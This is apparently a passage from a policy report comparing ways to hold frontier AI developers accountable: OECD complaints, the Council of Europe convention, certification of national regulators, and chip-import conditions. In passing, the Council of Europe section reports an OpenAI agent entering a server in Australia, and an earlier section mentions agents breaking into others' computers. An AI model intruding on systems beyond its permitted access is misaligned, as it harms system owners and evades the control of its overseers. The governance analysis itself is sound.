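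Companies that ignore the Guiding Principles mainly face public pressure, which they can also ignore. In April 2025 a monitoring group invited OpenAI to respond to allegations of potential complicity in war crimes during Israel's war in Gaza. OpenAI did not reply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations*. Its silence is not evidence that the allegations were true, and one unanswered request is little evidence of how it usually responds. But Thrall found that even large listed companies outside the Global Compact answered about two-thirds of such requests.

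### A complaint about surveillance software

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises overlap heavily with the Guiding Principles but have a complaints procedure. About fifty governments, including all OECD members, have adopted the OECD guidelines. Each must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and handles complaints. A trade union, a campaign group or a person harmed by a company can complain, usually to the contact point of the country where the harm happened.

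A case about spyware shows how the procedure works for a secretive software company. In February 2013, Privacy International and four other groups complained to the UK contact point about Gamma International, a British company associated with FinFisher, a product that could secretly take control of a computer or phone. They alleged that Bahrain's government had used it against activists.

In June 2013 the contact point accepted part of the complaint, which meant only that the issues deserved a closer look. It offered mediation, but the two sides didn't reach an agreement, so officials examined the complaint themselves. In their final statement, published in February 2015, they did not uphold the claim that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, because they lacked the evidence. But they found that Gamma had no human rights policy and had not carried out proper due diligence, and they recommended that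 it adopt a policy and carry out due diligence. In a follow-up statement a year later, they concluded that Gamma had made no effective progress.

A complaint about a frontier model could go the same way. Contact points cannot force a company to hand over documents, so officials might never learn what a developer's safety tests had found. They could still establish, and say publicly, that the developer had no process for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Timing would be a greater problem, because the Gamma complaint took two years and a developer would probably replace the disputed model much sooner than that.

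Mediation can achieve more when a company wants to settle. In October 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the same British office about SOCO, an oil company exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Eight months later SOCO agreed not to drill there unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. SOCO was also facing a public campaign over the park's gorillas. People harmed by AI models will probably rarely attract that kind of sympathy.

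### How often complaints succeed

Contact points have received more than 600 complaints since 2000. According to the OECD, about half of the complaints they accepted for examination between 2011 and 2015 ended in an agreement, and about 36 per cent led the company to change an internal policy. In 2015, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 250 complaints from communities, individuals and campaign groups and found that only about 1 per cent had directly improved conditions for the victims.

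Both figures could be right. The OECD left out complaints that contact points had rejected, and counted agreements and new policies as results. OECD Watch included the rejected complaints and asked whether anyone's life had improved. A policy change at an AI developer might matter more than these figures show, since one decision about testing affects everyone who might encounter the model. But Gamma's case shows that a company can receive a recommendation to change its policy and do nothing.

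A few governments punish companies that refuse to take part in the complaints procedure. In 2015 Canada withdrew its trade promotion services from China Gold International, a Chinese-controlled company listed in Toronto, after it declined to engage with a complaint about a mine in Tibet. Losing such services would matter little to OpenAI or Google, but a ban on selling to the government would matter much more. A country could make such a ban a penalty for refusing to take part, without a new treaty.

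Some complaints have touched on AI. In 2020 a Swiss campaign group complained about the bank UBS, whose funds held shares in Hikvision, a Chinese maker of cameras with facial recognition. In 2021 Rohingya refugees complained about Meta over Facebook's part in spreading hatred in Myanmar, including through its recommendation algorithms. No public complaint appears to address how a developer trained, tested or released a frontier model.

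### The OECD's guidance for AI

Such a complaint would be easier to write now, because the OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February. Under its six steps, a company should build responsible conduct into its management; look for harm; stop, prevent or reduce it; check the results; report on them; and help provide a remedy where appropriate. The guidance is voluntary, but contact points can use it when they decide complaints.

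The guidance covers three groups of companies: those that supply money, data, computing power and other inputs; those that design, build and run AI systems; and those that use them. A frontier developer belongs mainly to the second group, but including suppliers is useful because a campaign group could ask an investor or a cloud provider what it had done to check a developer's safety practices, even if the developer refused to answer. The investor and the provider might also come under a more active contact point, depending on where they are based.

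The OECD also addresses the worry that cooperating on safety could break competition law. It considers credible joint initiatives on responsible conduct usually compatible with that law, and recommends that companies consult the competition authorities and work openly. This position would help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI with shared testing methods, but it does not legally protect an agreement to slow down.

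*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign network OECD Watch, criticises the OECD's guidance for not setting out the wide range of harms AI can cause, or addressing governments that might use AI for repression. The OECD deliberately avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date, which is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. But this leaves each company to identify its own priorities. A developer could study bias thoroughly, neglect the danger that its agents might break into other people's computers, and still claim to have followed all six steps. OECD Watch nevertheless advises campaign groups to cite the guidance in complaints, and the OECD plans worked examples that may make it more specific.

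### Home states outside the OECD system

The United States, France, Canada and South Korea have adopted the guidelines. China and the United Arab Emirates have not, so neither has a contact point that could take complaints about DeepSeek or G42. The guidelines also cover foreign companies that operate in a participating country, so someone in Germany could complain to the German contact point about what DeepSeek did in Germany. But German officials would have trouble examining how DeepSeek had tested its models in China.

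Contact points differ in what they are willing to do. The American one has traditionally offered mediation without ruling on whether a company broke the guidelines, so a developer that refused to mediate in the United States would probably avoid even the kind of public criticism that Gamma received in Britain.

### What the Council of Europe's convention asks of states

A treaty can fill this gap by obliging governments to regulate companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does so only loosely. The Council of Europe (2024) text requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It must then declare which of two methods it will use:

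- It can apply the convention's own principles and obligations to companies, including those on transparency, accountability and remedies.
- It can take "other appropriate measures", which it chooses itself.

A party can change its declaration at any time. Norway has said it will apply the convention's obligations to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so the convention adds little to what companies already have to do there. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

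The convention also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing an unreleased agent with internet access might meet that condition. But a developer whose agent had entered a server containing only statistics, as OpenAI's did in Australia, could argue that the agent had not threatened anyone's rights.

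The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. The treaty register in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, so the convention could take effect without the United States.

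Companies can also work with the Council of Europe voluntarily. In 2026 Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement with it to promote human rights in the age of AI. The agreement does not change what any government must require of the company.

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights at the UN since 2014. A 2023 draft would oblige states to make companies carry out due diligence and to hold them legally liable for abuses. It is unclear whether governments will ever finish the treaty.

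### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a treaty system with much stronger incentives. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. It would work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each country passes laws that meet the standards and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
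3. The organisation audits the laws and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but can't ground a plane. The US aviation regulator separately assesses governments against the same standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short. This gives governments that want their airlines to fly there a strong reason to comply.

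Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Data centres would be barred from renting computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training frontier models. One possible threshold in the proposal is 10²⁴ computing operations for training a model. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many, so a threshold that low would now cover far more than frontier models, though the proposal allows for raising it.

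Certifying countries has a practical advantage over inspecting companies. OpenAI would show its test records to American officials and DeepSeek would show its records to Chinese ones, so neither would have to admit inspectors from a rival country. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Certification could also cover models that a company uses only internally, which an ordinary product rule would not cover. If the standards required home regulators to oversee internal use, a country whose regulators failed to do so would lose its certificate, and its companies would lose their export markets.

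The organisation would have to judge governments fairly, which may be harder than judging companies. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the proposal's models, assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. It put the United Arab Emirates on its "grey list" in 2022 and removed it two years later, after the country tightened its controls. The United States has never been listed, although the task force gave it the lowest possible rating in 2016 for identifying companies' real owners. An AI organisation might be just as reluctant to fail the United States, the most important country for AI.

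Trade pressure would also work differently in AI. A country with a huge aviation market can turn away airlines that need access to it, but in AI the United States is both a huge market and the main supplier. If Europe and Japan banned products whose supply chains included uncertified American AI, they would lose the models their own companies use, and customs officials would have to find out whether a foreign manufacturer had used an American model to design a car or a medicine. A ban on selling the models themselves would be much easier to enforce, but it would still hurt the countries that imposed it, so the threat might be hard to believe.

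Some countries may hesitate to punish others, so one option in the proposal is to certify a country only if it has already written the trade restrictions into its laws. Enforcement would then happen unless governments agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version would take more political will at the start and could collapse if a few large markets left. They also suggest that a small group of countries could begin and admit others later.

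### Advanced chips for certified countries

Belfield proposes enforcing regulation mainly by restricting chip imports. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards and monitor countries' and companies' compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Unlike in Trager and colleagues' plan, the agency might eventually inspect data centres itself.

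The agreement would begin with a register that gave every advanced chip a unique number. Governments would then track each chip from factory to data centre and audit some at random. Later, chips could have built-in features that help inspectors check how owners use them. Belfield argues that the chip supply is unusually easy to control, since many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each product on the main nuclear export list.

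The plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge numbers of the newest chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken the plan. A country that made its own chips would also weaken it. China is trying to do this, and every year of export controls gives it more reason to continue.

A chip condition would put the most pressure on countries that import chips and train few frontier models, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would put the least pressure on the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips and the government already controls their export. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, but all three rely on American military protection. The United States might well accept a system that limited only other countries, but those countries would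 have less reason to join if the United States did not accept certification too.

### Reach and force

The table compares how many companies each approach covers with what it could make them do.

| Approach | Companies it covers | Strongest consequence | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Every company | Public criticism | A body that can judge companies |
| OECD complaints | Companies operating in or from about fifty countries | A public finding, and in a few countries lost trade support | Access to documents; China |
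| Council of Europe convention | As many as each party decides | Whatever national law provides | Four more ratifications |
| Certified regulators | Companies in certified countries and those selling to them | Loss of a licence or a market | Agreed standards; the United States and China |
| Chip conditions | Companies in countries that import advanced chips | No new advanced chips | American agreement to accept certification itself |

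The Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines cover nearly every frontier developer because they compel so little. Governments could accept them without changing much, and companies can disregard them with few consequences. Under a certification treaty, a developer could lose its licence, but the United States and China would each have to join or at least copy the treaty's standards for it to reach their developers, and the United States rejects global rules on AI.

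Voluntary standards can become law in markets that matter to developers. The EU has turned much of the due diligence in the OECD guidelines into a directive for very large companies. Lawmakers have since narrowed it, and from 2029 it will apply to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in yearly revenue, and to foreign companies with that much revenue in the EU. Google, Microsoft and Meta are well above the threshold. But the directive mainly covers a company's own operations and its suppliers. It could make Meta responsible for how a contractor treats data labellers, but would rarely apply to what customers do with a model.

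A few governments could go further without waiting for the United States or China. They could agree on what they expect of a developer's home regulator and refuse to buy from developers whose regulators fall short. The effect would depend on how much those governments buy. An American developer might accept closer supervision to avoid losing its contracts with the EU, Britain and Japan all at once, but it could not arrange that supervision alone. The US government would have to pass a law, or at least let a regulator act, and foreign buyers could only give the developer a reason to ask for this.
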